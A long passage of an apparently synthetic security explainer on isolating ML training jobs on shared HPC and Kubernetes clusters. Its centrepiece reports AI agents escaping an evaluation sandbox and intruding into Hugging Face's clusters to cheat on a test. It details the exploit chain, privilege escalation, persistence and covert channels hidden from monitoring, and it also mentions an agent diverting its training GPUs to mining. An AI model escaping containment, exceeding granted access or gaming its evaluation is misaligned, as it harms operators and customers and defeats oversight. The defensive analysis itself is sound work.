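# Securing machine-learning training pipelines on shared HPC and multi-tenant cloud clusters

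## How a training job runs on a shared cluster

A training pipeline is the chain of programs used to train a machine-learning model. Some collect data and convert it into a compact form, one adjusts the model's parameters as it reads that data, and others save and test the result. A large model needs more processors than one computer holds, so its pipeline runs on a cluster, a set of networked machines that work on one problem. Each machine, physical or virtual, is called a node. Clusters are expensive, and few organisations can give every project its own. Research groups share a national supercomputer, teams share their company's cluster, and unrelated companies rent parts of the same cloud data centre.

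A tenant is a person, team or customer who shares a cluster with others and should not be able to affect them. Two university groups that train models on one supercomputer are separate tenants, and if a student in one group can delete the other group's data, the separation between them has failed. Who counts as a tenant depends on the setting. *Multi-tenancy*, a page in the documentation for the cluster manager Kubernetes, distinguishes two cases. In one, several teams in an organisation share a cluster, often with some trust between them. In the other, a vendor uses a cluster to run a separate copy of its service for each customer, and the customers do not access the cluster directly.

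Sharing a cluster is riskier because training pipelines load datasets, models and software packages from strangers. Any hostile code they contain runs with whatever access the pipeline has. The blast radius of a component is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after compromising it. If a program converts datasets and can write to a single directory, its blast radius is that directory. If it can also read a password to the group's storage account, its blast radius includes the account. An attacker who uses the password to enter the account is performing lateral movement, which means using access to one component to gain access to another.

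A job is the unit of work a user submits to a cluster, and how far an attacker gets depends on the parts the job passes through. Large training jobs commonly run on high-performance computing (HPC) systems, which most people know as supercomputers, or on clusters managed by Kubernetes, often in a commercial cloud.

### Users, the kernel and containers

Shared HPC and cloud clusters both normally run Linux and rely on the same few mechanisms to keep tenants apart. Every running program is a process with a numeric user ID. The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls the node's memory, devices and files. When a process tries to open a file, the kernel checks the process's user ID against the file's permissions. Ordinary file permissions do not restrict root, the administrator account, which has user ID 0.

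File permissions and operating system enforcement are often the only boundaries between users of an HPC system, according to *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-223. A flaw that gives an ordinary user root access therefore does more harm on such a system than on a laptop with one owner.

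Linux namespaces and control groups also limit what a process can see and use. A namespace gives a group of processes what appears to be its own copy of a resource that the whole machine shares. Linux manual pages' *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, including those for process IDs, mounted file systems, network devices and user IDs. A process in its own process-ID namespace cannot see the other programs on the node, and one in its own mount namespace can have a different directory tree. Control groups cap the processor time and memory that a group of processes may use. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, the kernel slows a workload that reaches its processor limit and kills one that exceeds its memory limit.

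A container is a set of ordinary processes inside namespaces and control groups. It starts from a container image, a packaged file system with a program and its dependencies, so the program has the library versions it needs on any node. Its processes still make their requests to the node's kernel, which all containers on that node share.

A virtual machine, unlike a container, boots its own kernel on simulated hardware provided by a program called a hypervisor. If an attacker inside a container exploits a Linux kernel flaw that grants root, they can take over the node and every container on it. The same exploit inside a virtual machine compromises only that machine's kernel, and the attacker must still break the hypervisor to go further. The Kubernetes project considers containers the weaker boundary for this reason, and adds that containers also mount some of the node's system directories.

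Virtual machines bring their own risks. Guo and colleagues count hypervisors and the software that manages them as extra attack surface that someone must configure well. A cloud node is often already a virtual machine. If two tenants' containers run inside it, they share its kernel, and the hypervisor does not separate them.

### The job on a supercomputer

Guo and colleagues divide an HPC system into four zones by function. The access zone holds the login nodes, data transfer nodes and web portals that people use to reach the system, and is the only zone that connects directly to outside networks. The management zone runs the job scheduler and the other services that administrators use to configure and monitor the rest of the system. The high-performance computing zone is the pool of compute nodes and the fast network between them. The data storage zone holds the file systems with users'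 data. NIST intends the scheme as a conceptual guide, and lists controls in a companion publication, SP 800-234.

A training job begins in the access zone, where a researcher logs in to a login node from the internet. The researcher's credential is the first thing to cross a boundary, and Guo and colleagues recommend a second proof of identity at this point. The dataset arrives through a data transfer node and then goes into the storage zone. Many centres do not put an ordinary firewall in front of data transfer nodes because it would slow large transfers.

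The researcher then writes a job script, a short text file that specifies how many nodes the job needs and what to run on them. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for Alps, the supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The script requests 64 nodes with four tasks on each and starts the same Python training program in every task, for a total of 256 copies, one per graphics processor (GPU).

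Submitting the script sends a request from the access zone to the management zone. On many systems, the request goes to the controller of Slurm, an open-source scheduler. The controller is part of the control plane, the services that control what runs where and who may do what. Slurm uses a secret key to verify who sent the request. In its *Quick Start Administrator Guide*, Slurm's developer, SchedMD, tells administrators to install the same key file on every node and to keep user IDs identical across the cluster, so that each ID refers to the same person everywhere. This is secure only while users cannot read the key. SchedMD warns that people with root on a machine that submits jobs could read it and run jobs as root on the cluster. Centres therefore have good reason to administer the login nodes themselves and to refuse submissions from researchers' own workstations.

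The controller places the request in a queue, which SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide* calls a partition. Each partition is a set of nodes with its own limits on job size, running time and permitted users. When enough nodes are free, the controller contacts a Slurm service on each of them, and the job crosses from the management zone into the computing zone. That service must run as root because it starts processes for many users. It launches the training program under the researcher's own user ID. The controller needs fewer privileges, and SchedMD recommends running it under an ordinary service account. Slurm alone does not stop users from logging in to a node that is running someone else's job, so administrators have to install an extra login module to prevent this.

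Once training starts, the nodes exchange intermediate results many times a minute over an interconnect such as InfiniBand or Slingshot. These networks save time by letting one node read and write another's memory directly. As Guo and colleagues point out, the traffic may bypass the kernel, in which case the kernel's protections don't apply to it.

The program and data must already be on the nodes' local disks or a shared file system, because Slurm does not copy them to the nodes. The job therefore depends throughout on the link between the computing zone and the storage zone. HPC centres use parallel file systems such as Lustre, which spread files over many servers and serve thousands of nodes at once. The training program reads small batches in random order and periodically writes a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state that lets the run resume after a failure. Schuppli and colleagues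 write that regular checkpointing can produce up to terabytes of data in thousands of files. When the job ends, the last checkpoint stays in the storage zone. The researcher fetches it through a login or transfer node, or moves it to slower long-term storage, before the centre deletes old files.

The boundary around storage is weaker than the diagram of zones suggests, because on most HPC file systems the node that mounts the file system enforces access to it. The storage servers rely on the node to identify the user. According to Guo and colleagues, an attacker who controls a machine that can mount the file system therefore has complete control over all the data in it. They add that root on one compute node may amount to root on every system in the HPC zones, depending on the configuration. An attacker who compromises a training job can reach only the files the researcher may read or change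 while holding just that researcher's user ID, but can reach every tenant's data after becoming root on a node.

Physically separating networks limits some of this. Guo and colleagues strongly recommend several private networks, each connected only to the nodes that need it. One is for management and only administrators can reach it, another carries the fast traffic between compute nodes and storage, and others are for users' logins.

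### The same job on a Kubernetes cluster

To run the job in a cloud, an engineer first builds a container image and uploads it to an image registry, a server that stores images and sends them to nodes. The engineer puts the dataset in an object store, which programs access through network requests that carry a credential. On a parallel file system, programs instead open files as if they were local.

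The engineer then sends a description of the job to the API server, the entry point to the Kubernetes control plane. The description specifies the image, the command to run and the resources the job needs. The API server checks that the engineer is allowed to create the job, then records it in etcd, a database that holds the cluster's state. Kubernetes turns the description into pods. A pod is a group of one or more containers that always run together on one node and share a network address. A scheduler assigns each pod to a suitable node, where an agent called the kubelet makes sure the pod's containers run. Once the node has fetched the image from the registry, a container runtime runs the containers.

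Kubernetes' design reflects its origins in web services. By default, its scheduler places each pod individually. This works well for a web server with interchangeable copies but badly for a training run, where 63 pods may sit idle until the scheduler places the 64th. The documentation for version 1.36 lists group scheduling as an early feature that is off by default.

Identity also works differently. On the supercomputer, the researcher's user ID follows the job to every node and determines which files it can open. In Kubernetes, the user ID inside a container is a setting in the pod's description, and Kubernetes guidance recommends a value other than root. This ID doesn't identify who submitted the job. Rules at the API server control permission to create or change things in the cluster, and the pod's access to the dataset depends on what credential it can obtain.

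A training program uses credentials to read its data from the object store and write its checkpoints back. One source of these credentials is the instance metadata service, a local address on a cloud machine that provides information and temporary credentials for that machine. With this service, the engineer doesn't have to put a password in the job description. However, the credentials belong to the machine, so if the operator leaves the address open to every pod, a hostile program in one pod can act with all the rights that the operator gave the node.

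A Kubernetes namespace, unlike a Linux namespace, is a named group of objects in the control plane, such as one team's pods and settings. An administrator can attach permissions and quotas to it. The Kubernetes project considers permissions the most important form of isolation in the control plane, because a tenant who can edit another tenant's objects can disable the other protections. But a Kubernetes namespace does not isolate running processes. Pods from two namespaces may share a node and its kernel, and by default every pod in the cluster can open network connections to every other pod.

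Giving each tenant separate nodes limits the damage from a container escape, because the attacker finds only that tenant's containers on the node. However, all tenants still share the API server, and the kubelet on the compromised node has permissions there. A skilled attacker could use those permissions to move laterally to workloads on other nodes, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

NIST's four zones also apply to this cluster. The API server, etcd and the scheduler belong to the management zone, the nodes that run training pods to the computing zone, and the object store to the data storage zone. Separate cables and switches can mark the boundaries between zones in a supercomputer, but a cloud customer has to set them with virtual networks and access rules. Guo and colleagues explain that the provider is usually responsible for everything below the customer's operating system,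 including the physical machines, while the customer is responsible for the operating system and everything on it.

### Vetted users and strangers

These designs reflect different expectations about who the tenants are. HPC centres developed around scientists who had been vetted by an institution, shared a file system and wanted results quickly. Guo and colleagues report that such users may value security only if it does not slow the machine, and that most centres prioritise performance over security tools when allocating resources. Commercial clouds sell to customers they do not know. *Tenant Isolation*, AWS's guidance for its managed Kubernetes service, recommends strict network rules and a further barrier around each pod when the operator assumes that tenants run untrusted code. One such barrier is a micro-VM, a small virtual machine that runs one workload on its own kernel.

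The difference in how far HPC and cloud operators trust their users comes more from habit than from technology. A company may trust the teams that share its Kubernetes cluster as much as a supercomputing centre trusts its physicists, and an HPC centre can start to host people it knows less well.

CSCS went through that second change with Alps, which has 10,752 GPUs and reached full capacity in 2024. Machine-learning researchers had been using it since an early-access phase in 2023. According to Schuppli and colleagues, many of them had never worked with a batch queue. They expected to bring their own containers, often ready-made ones from hardware vendors, and to add Python packages as they went. They also wanted services that run all the time, such as experiment trackers, which batch schedulers handle poorly. In response, CSCS took on many of the parts of a cloud and some of its problems.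 It introduced a system in which a short text file names the container environment and Slurm starts the job inside it. It also proposed a Kubernetes cluster whose control plane runs on ordinary virtual machines, while the GPU work runs on Alps nodes hidden from the internet.

The centre's security position also changed. Schuppli and colleagues write that their users' goals had generally matched the centre's own, which they consider an advantage. The machine-learning community is much larger than the groups they were used to, changes faster and attracts more public attention, and they consider its code a more attractive target. They say attackers could use hostile code inside shared model files or counterfeit software packages. They also worry about datasets that consist of web links, because some of the links now lead to malware. They report attempts to use the centre's machines to crack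 captchas, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots.

CSCS now has a firewall that monitors all outbound traffic, flags suspicious activity and can block its source. The centre forbids large-scale web crawling from Alps, partly because other companies might blacklist its addresses, and it encourages users to take images from registries that scan for known flaws. This account is based on the operator's own experience, with no count of incidents and no test of whether the monitoring would catch a careful intruder. Most of these measures also act only after a job has done something visible, or depend on users' good sense. CSCS confines jobs more tightly by partitioning Alps into separate software-defined clusters for different communities, though Schuppli and colleagues note that the underlying storage has to support the partition too.

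## The July 2026 intrusion through Hugging Face's dataset pipeline

Hugging Face runs a website where people publish machine-learning models and datasets, and many training pipelines download from it. In July 2026, an AI agent used a malicious dataset of the kind CSCS worries about to run code inside the company's production systems. The agent stayed for about two and a half days and gained administrative control of several Kubernetes clusters.

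Hugging Face published two accounts of the intrusion. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a short notice from 16 July, when the company was still assessing the damage. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is a detailed timeline from 27 July. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, posted by skybrian, reproduces long extracts from that timeline.

The intruders were two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. OpenAI was running them as agents to test their hacking ability, with certain safeguards off, when they escaped through a flaw in the test environment's package service. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying it believes the models broke in to cheat on the test.

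Hugging Face treats the models as a single agent. The agent worked from a code-testing sandbox at an outside provider, which *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) identifies as Modal. The sandbox had no direct network path to Hugging Face's cluster. The agent got in by submitting a dataset for the company to process, as any user could.

### Workers that open anyone's dataset

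Visitors to Hugging Face's website can browse and search many datasets without downloading them. To allow this, a service opens the uploaded files, works out their structure and converts them into a standard format. It does this with workers, which are processes or containers that carry out jobs for a service or its users. Hugging Face ran these workers in pods on a production Kubernetes cluster.

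Datasets come in many layouts, so an uploader can include a configuration, a short text that lists the dataset's parts and where to find them. The worker's loader follows this configuration, so a stranger can choose, within the loader's limits, which files the worker opens and how it reads them. According to Hugging Face, both of the flaws that let the agent in were in this loader.

Every uploader is in effect a tenant of this service, and working isolation between tenants would limit a compromised worker to the dataset it was converting. But the workers had credentials in their environment and could reach the instance metadata service, so anyone who took over a worker could access much more.

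### Reading the worker's own files

The agent first exploited a flaw in how the loader handled HDF5, a file format for large arrays of numbers. An HDF5 file can use external storage, in which case it contains only a description of the array and the name of another file that holds the numbers. A scientist might use this to describe existing raw data without copying it. When a program opens such a file, the HDF5 library looks for the second file on the machine running the program.

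The agent's dataset referred to files on Hugging Face's worker, and the worker returned their contents as if they were data. The agent obtained the worker's source code and the pod's environment, the named values that a program receives when it starts. Operators often put passwords and access tokens there for convenience, and Hugging Face says that this pod's environment contained secrets and tokens. The agent had not yet run any code on the worker.

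The check on where data could come from failed. According to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, the loader's list of permitted web addresses did not cover paths on the local disk. Noze describes the malicious input as a configuration that pointed to local paths and does not mention external storage. The same controls would have stopped the attack whether it used local paths or external storage. The loader could have rejected any reference to a file outside the dataset, or the operator could have given the worker a file system containing only the dataset. Keeping credentials out of the environment would not have prevented the read, but the agent would have gained much less from it.

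In its 16 July notice, Hugging Face called this flaw a "remote-code dataset loader", which suggests a loader that runs a program supplied with the dataset. Its 27 July timeline instead describes the file-reading flaw. Elastic, a security company, treats the later version as a clarification, which is plausible given how early the notice came. An operator who read only the notice might stop running scripts that come with datasets and consider the problem solved. That precaution is sensible, but it would not have prevented this read, because the worker's normal file-reading code performed it.

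### A configuration field that ran code

The agent later found a way to run its own code through a flaw in how the loader used templates. A template is text with gaps for a program to fill in. Jinja2, a common template library for Python, can also evaluate expressions inside those gaps. If an outsider writes the template, an expression may be able to reach Python's built-in functions and run any code the outsider chooses.

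Hugging Face's loader passed part of the uploaded configuration through the Jinja2 template engine. One field should have held a number giving a position within a file. The agent put an expression there instead, and the worker evaluated it inside a production pod. The loader had treated data as instructions. It could have rejected any value in that field that was not a number, or never treated uploaded text as a template.

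Once the agent could run code as well as read files, it could make network requests from inside the cluster under the worker's identity and try each credential it had found. It also had the worker's source code, which would have shown how the loader treated every other field.

### From the pod to the node

Code that runs in a pod should have only that pod's permissions. The agent got past this limit by obtaining the node's temporary credentials from the instance metadata service. noze reports that the agent then used these credentials to pose as the node and request new service-account tokens from the control plane. Kubernetes workloads use these tokens to identify themselves to the control plane. Willison also mentions the theft of a service-account token.

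The missing control was a rule to block traffic from pods to the metadata address. A program that converts datasets does not need its node's credentials. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked this traffic for all pods in the cluster only after the incident.

At 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the agent created a privileged pod with the node's file system mounted inside it. Such a pod runs without most of the restrictions that normally separate it from its node, so the agent now had root on the node and could access the credentials of any other pod there. It then set up copies of itself across eleven nodes. The copies restarted when they stopped, so deleting one suspicious pod would not have removed the agent.

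Two controls failed here. At least one of the agent's credentials must have allowed it to create pods, and the cluster accepted the pod's settings. Admission control, which checks a workload's settings before the cluster starts it, can reject privileged containers and mounts of the node's file system. A few system services need such settings, and an administrator can exempt them by name.

SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored reprint of a report by the security company HiddenLayer, provides evidence about these hours from outside Hugging Face. It describes two public repositories on Hugging Face's site where the agent stored its working files. HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects and retrieved 510 of them. They include the source code of the agent's tools, the output of its commands and files it had stolen. The agent uploaded them between 17:01 UTC on 11 July and 01:38 the next morning,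 a period that includes the creation of the privileged pod and the steps that followed. HiddenLayer sells security products, and only part of that day's activity passed through the two repositories. But the material came from the agent rather than from Hugging Face's logs, so it is a useful check on Hugging Face's account.

### One credential for several clusters

At 22:43 UTC, less than three hours after creating the privileged pod, the agent used a stolen system credential to gain administrative access to several internal clusters. The credential belonged to a connector that the clusters shared. noze explains that someone had mistakenly made the connector a member of system:masters when setting up its account. Members of this built-in Kubernetes group have full control of a cluster.

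This was a failure to limit a credential to its task. A connector normally needs only a few specific permissions, and it can have a separate credential for each cluster. With that setup, stealing one credential would have given the agent only those permissions on one cluster. An administrator could also have found the mistake by listing the group's members and checking why each one was there. That check takes little effort, but somebody has to remember to do it, because excess permissions don't stop a connector from working.

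The agent had another way out of the first cluster besides the connector. At 21:23 it had already used a stolen key to add the compromised node to the company's virtual private network (VPN), which links machines as if they were on one internal network. The next day it joined the same network from its outside sandbox and reached 181 devices. The key had access rights meant for the company's automated build systems. It would have been much less useful to an attacker if it had worked only on one named machine or expired after a single build.

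The agent also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets. Services used this key to sign identity tokens and trusted any token with a valid signature, so anyone who held the key could make new tokens. Short expiry times, usually a good defence against stolen tokens, do not help when an attacker can make new ones. To prevent this, an operator can keep the signing key in a separate service that signs approved requests and never releases the key. Once a key has leaked, the operator must replace it and revoke any stolen tokens.

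Another credential, belonging to a GitHub app, gave the agent write access to Hugging Face's source code. The agent opened a pull request (a proposed code change) to see how the company's automated build system would respond. This part of the intrusion could have done the most damage to others, because Hugging Face publishes software packages and container images that they install in their own pipelines, and a hidden change could have spread to all of those pipelines.

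### How the agent stayed in contact

An attacker who has taken over a machine needs a way to send it instructions and receive the results. Defenders often look for traffic to servers with a bad reputation, but the agent set up no servers of its own. According to Noze, it used public services, including sites for sharing text and files and a service that records incoming web requests. The agent also hid compressed data in public datasets on Hugging Face's own platform.

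Hugging Face had some controls on egress, the network traffic that leaves a job, a cluster or an organisation. These worked as designed and blocked the agent's direct connections, but they still allowed traffic to a public web app on the company's site that forwarded requests to other addresses. The agent used this app to reach the blocked destinations.

The agent also encoded its messages, which made the clean-up harder because Hugging Face had to know which credentials had leaked to decide which to replace. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. They found the rest after working out the encoding. Stopping at the simple search might have left those secrets in use.

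### What the agent did with its access

According to its replay of the incident, Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 groups of related activity. The true number may be higher, because investigators could count only the actions they reconstructed from their own logs and from logs they retrieved from the outside sandbox. The total also includes actions that did not involve Hugging Face's clusters. Noze counts 3,779 actions on 9 July, when the agent was escaping from OpenAI's test environment and building its communication channel. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or 44 per cent of the total.

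Most of the agent's actions failed, according to Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune that the agent made every potentially destructive request to the cloud provider using a setting that only simulates the result. He thought the agent was finding out what it could do, not trying to break things.

The damage to customers was small. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agent accessed was a set of test solutions in five datasets, for ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The only customer records it read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The agent read that server's internal database but did not write to it, and noze adds that network traffic records rule out a bulk copy. Because these records show how much data moved and where, they are good evidence against a large theft, but a small one would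 be harder to rule out.

Hugging Face also checked whether the agent had tampered with its software, and found no unauthorised commits, branches or changes to its build procedures. Its published packages and container images matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Any change to a file changes its digest, so the match is strong evidence that the files were not altered, provided that the agent could not also alter the list of expected digests.

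Hugging Face's controls were only partly responsible for this outcome. By the evening of 11 July, the agent had administrative access to several clusters, and it also obtained write access to source code. Compromising one dataset worker therefore made far more damage possible than actually occurred. The agent was looking for the answers to a test, but a criminal with the same access might have tried to steal customers' private models or make a hidden change to a popular package.

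### Detection and repairs

Several of Hugging Face's monitoring systems detected the agent while it was active. According to noze's summary of the timeline, nobody connected the signals in time, and the alerts did not get the priority they needed. But according to the 16 July notice, an automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected the signals and revealed the attack. Both accounts can be true if the system made the connection late. The intrusion took place largely over a weekend, and one of the company's fixes was to ensure that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

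During the investigation, Hugging Face first sent the agent's commands to commercial AI models for analysis, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they looked like an attack. The company then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

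According to the notice, Hugging Face also closed the two flaws in the loader, removed the agent from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised nodes. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It introduced stricter admission control, which is directly relevant to the privileged pod, and added other guardrails that the notice does not specify.

The notice lists no change to where the dataset workers run or which credentials they hold. The lessons in the 27 July timeline address that problem more directly by recommending narrow trust boundaries and short-lived credentials. Fixing two flaws in the loader is necessary, but it will still read complicated files from strangers, and anyone who finds another flaw will start with whatever access the worker has at that time.

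### Which single change would have stopped it earliest

*Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, an analysis by Akamai, which sells security services, divides the attack into seven steps and notes that all are well-known techniques. Hugging Face agrees that a capable human attacker could have found and used the same flaws. In its view, the difference was that the agent could try a great many paths and quickly replace the ones that failed. A control that closes only one path is therefore less useful against such an attacker, which will soon try the others.

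Stopping the loader from reading local files was the earliest possible fix, but it probably would not have been enough by itself. The template flaw let the agent run code on the same kind of worker, and that code could have read the same environment and source code. Hugging Face would have had to fix both flaws in advance, along with any others the agent might have found.

Blocking the metadata service was the simplest option, since one network rule can cover every pod, and it would have kept the node's credentials from the agent. The agent already had the pod's own secrets and tokens, so it might still have continued the intrusion, depending on what those allowed. Admission control would have acted one step later, denying the agent root on the node. Correcting the connector's account would have taken effect only after the agent had used the VPN key to get onto the internal network.

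The earliest change that would have worked against both flaws was to convert each dataset in its own micro-VM. The VM would have had no long-lived credentials and no network route to the metadata service or the API server, and the operator would have deleted it after the job. A malicious dataset could still have taken over the VM, but the agent would have found only its own files and the converter's program there. It would have needed a flaw in the hypervisor, or in the service that collects the results, to get any further.

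This would take more work than adding a network rule. Every conversion would take longer to start, and engineers would have to maintain a second way of running workloads. The service that collects the results would also have to treat each converted file as untrusted, because a compromised worker can write anything into its output.

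## Deciding what to protect and mapping what a compromised job can reach

Running every dataset conversion, notebook and training run in its own micro-VM would be slow and expensive, so an operator has to decide which jobs justify it. That depends on what an attacker might want from the cluster and which jobs could give access to it. Hugging Face's dataset workers held little worth stealing in itself, but their credentials gave access to several clusters.

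### What a training cluster offers an attacker

Few other systems combine untrusted input, broad access and valuable output as a training job does. The job opens files from the internet, often with write access to shared storage and credentials for the object store, the image registry and other services. It produces model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which can take months of GPU time to produce. Anyone who can read the weight files can copy them in far less time. A public web server also takes input from strangers, but it can run with few privileges and hold little of value, while a payroll database holds valuable data but doesn't need to open files from the internet.

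The GPUs are valuable too, and many are easy to find. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a survey by the firm Lava, which scanned the internet four times between March and May 2026 for a common GPU monitoring program. More than 2,000 servers let anyone read the program's output without a password. The output covered over 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations, which Lava valued at about $100 million. It includes each GPU's exact model and how heavily it is in use. Reading it does not give control of the GPU, so the survey shows how easily an attacker could pick a target but gives little evidence of how many of these clusters an attacker could enter.

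### Criminals who want computing time

Criminals outside the organisation often want to use its GPUs and processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means running repetitive calculations that a currency's network rewards with new coins. An attacker who can run one program on a powerful machine can start earning money this way without access to anything else.

Akamai's *Cryptominers' Anatomy* measured which sectors cryptomining malware affects by looking for traffic between infected machines and public mining pools, which combine the work of many miners. Higher education was among the most affected sectors. Akamai presumes this is because universities have large computing resources that often go unattended. The method misses miners that use private pools or hide their traffic.

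Microsoft detected an early attack on machine-learning clusters in April 2020, when it noticed the same suspicious container image on tens of Kubernetes clusters. The image contained XMRig, a program that mines the currency Monero, according to Microsoft's *Misconfigured Kubeflow workloads are a security risk* (2020). Most of the clusters ran Kubeflow, a machine-learning toolkit for Kubernetes, and Microsoft inferred that the attackers had come in through it. Kubeflow's dashboard is reachable only from inside the cluster by default, but some users had opened it to the internet, probably to avoid setting up a tunnel each time. Anyone who found the dashboard could then start containers. The known loss was computing time. Requiring authentication on the dashboard or keeping the default setting would have stopped the attackers. *New large-scale campaign targets Kubeflow* (Weizman, 2021) reports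 that Microsoft found another campaign against Kubeflow a year later.

Supercomputers had a similar problem in May 2020, although those attackers used valid logins. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* lists incidents in Barcelona, Jülich, Dresden and Bavaria, and at CSCS, the Swiss centre that now runs Alps. The security team of EGI, a federation of research data centres, warned that a group was mining Monero and moving between academic centres using stolen credentials for SSH, the standard way to log in to a remote machine. Researchers often have accounts at several centres. According to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*, the mining software ran only at night in one case to avoid notice, and the attackers had root access in at least one case.

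These incidents may not be connected. Infosecurity Magazine reported that EGI's team analysed two incidents and considered them only potentially related. EGI (2020) also said it had no evidence of an attack on its own federation's data centres. The clearest loss was at ARCHER, a national research supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER's login nodes exploited in cyber-attack* (Corfield, 2020) describes how administrators cut off users' access and replaced every password and SSH key. But *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (The Block, 2020) reports that the university denied the incident involved mining.

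Requiring a second proof of identity at login makes a stolen SSH key much less useful. Without one, a key stolen at one centre can give access to an account at another, and the second centre may learn of the theft only by chance. In Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, the timeline of the University of Bath's response begins with an email about ARCHER that the HPC manager forwarded while on paternity leave.

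The largest of these campaigns exploited Ray, an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Ray's job interface runs any job it receives without checking who sent it. The Hacker News (2025) explains that this flaw remained unpatched because of a long-standing design decision that operators should run Ray on an isolated network. Operators who exposed Ray to the internet lost that protection. Attackers exploited the flaw between September 2023 and March 2024, in a campaign that the security company Oligo named ShadowRay, and again in November 2025. Oligo reported that when GitLab removed the account distributing the second wave's malware, the attackers moved to GitHub within five days.

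In the second wave, attackers needed only one exposed interface to take over a whole cluster. According to Wiz, they used Ray's normal scheduling feature to send their program to every live machine, so they didn't need another flaw to spread. Oligo counted more than 200,000 Ray servers on the internet, but CyberScoop notes that researchers had confirmed only a portion of them as vulnerable or compromised. Rival groups fought over the computing time, and some hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring.

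In late October 2026, another group went further to hide its mining. The Hacker News' *SANSAR Linux Cryptomining Malware Uses Modified NVIDIA Library to Hide GPU Activity* (2026) describes the intrusion, which Elastic investigated and labelled REF3364. The attackers again entered through an exposed Ray job interface. They first inventoried the GPUs, later obtained root, and then installed miners and a hidden kernel module that could reload after a restart. They also altered the NVIDIA library that monitoring tools read from, so the tools showed the GPUs as idle, with false temperatures of 36 to 46°C and a false power draw of 100 to 200 watts. The victim therefore lost GPU time without the readings that would normally reveal the loss. Authentication or a firewall in front of the job interface would have blocked this entry.

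An attacker who can run a cryptocurrency miner in a job can also reach any credentials the job holds, so the loss may go beyond electricity and GPU time. PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists SSH keys, Kubernetes secrets, cloud keys and Hugging Face tokens among the items researchers saw on clusters in the first ShadowRay wave. According to the catalogue, an attacker could use a Hugging Face token to replace the victim's published models with malicious ones. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, likewise found attackers collecting credentials as well as mining on exposed AI systems. Removing the miner therefore solves only part of the problem, and the operator also has to replace those credentials.

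### Co-tenants, insiders and states

A malicious co-tenant already has permission to run jobs on the cluster, so a login page or firewall at its edge won't keep them out. They may want a neighbour's data or weights, or more than a fair share of the GPUs, and must cross the boundary between tenants to get them. The GPU itself can offer a way across. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that researchers corrupted a graphics card's memory despite its error correction and gained root on the host. They demonstrated the attack on a workstation card, and it matters most where tenants share a machine.

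Insiders are employees, contractors, students and administrators whose work gives them access. They might copy weights to take to a competitor, damage a rival team's training run, or use idle GPUs for a private project. An insider may not need to cross any technical boundary, because the permissions required for their work can be enough to do harm. For example, a researcher who is allowed to overwrite the team's checkpoints can ruin them with a command that looks like ordinary work. Narrower permissions reduce what one person can do, and requiring a second person's approval helps for rare and serious actions such as deleting all of a project's checkpoints. A job can also misuse its own access with no human attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* describes an experimental agent that diverted GPUs during its training.

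States may want to steal model weights or unpublished research, or to sabotage a rival's work, and they have the resources to stay hidden for a long time. Evidence is thin because successful spies leave few traces. After the ARCHER intrusion, unnamed sources suggested that hostile states might be after coronavirus research on the machine, according to Vumetric's *Danger zone! Brit research supercomputer ARCHER hit with SSH-nixing cyber attack* (2020). This was speculation, and the university later said it had found no evidence that research data was affected.

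These four kinds of attacker can exploit the same flaw for different goals. A miner may be satisfied with the first job it compromises, while a spy may pass through that job without using its GPUs, so an operator who watches only for busy GPUs could overlook the spy. Worrying only about theft could likewise leave the miner unnoticed. A miner can also sell stolen credentials to someone with other plans, so the first intruder's motive doesn't determine how they will be used.

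### Drawing the map

To find out what a compromised job can reach, an operator can draw the cluster as a directed graph. Each point is something an attacker might hold, such as control of a job, root on a machine, a token file, or permission to change images in the registry. An arrow, or edge, from one point to another means that holding the first gives the second. Edges have a direction because access often runs only one way. For example, root on a machine gives control of every container there, but control of a well-confined container should not give root.

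The blast radius of a job is every point that someone can reach from it by following edges. To compute it, the operator starts a list with the compromised job, adds every point to which an edge leads from anything on the list, and repeats this until nothing new appears. The graph is finite, so the process must stop, and the final list is the blast radius. A computer needs to examine each edge only once and can do this for a cluster with many thousands of edges, but finding the edges takes much longer than this computation.

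Some steps need two things. For example, a stolen registry token is useless without a network route to the registry. The operator can represent this as an extra point, "can log in to the registry", and add it to the list only when both the token and the route are already on it. Without this rule, the map would exaggerate the blast radius of jobs that hold a token but have no route to the registry.

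A network diagram shows the routes between machines but leaves out many edges, because training tools store credentials for one another. Hawkins, in *Becoming the trainer*, traced these connections for X-Force Red, a team at IBM that attacks clients' systems with their permission. He picks out four highly privileged components:

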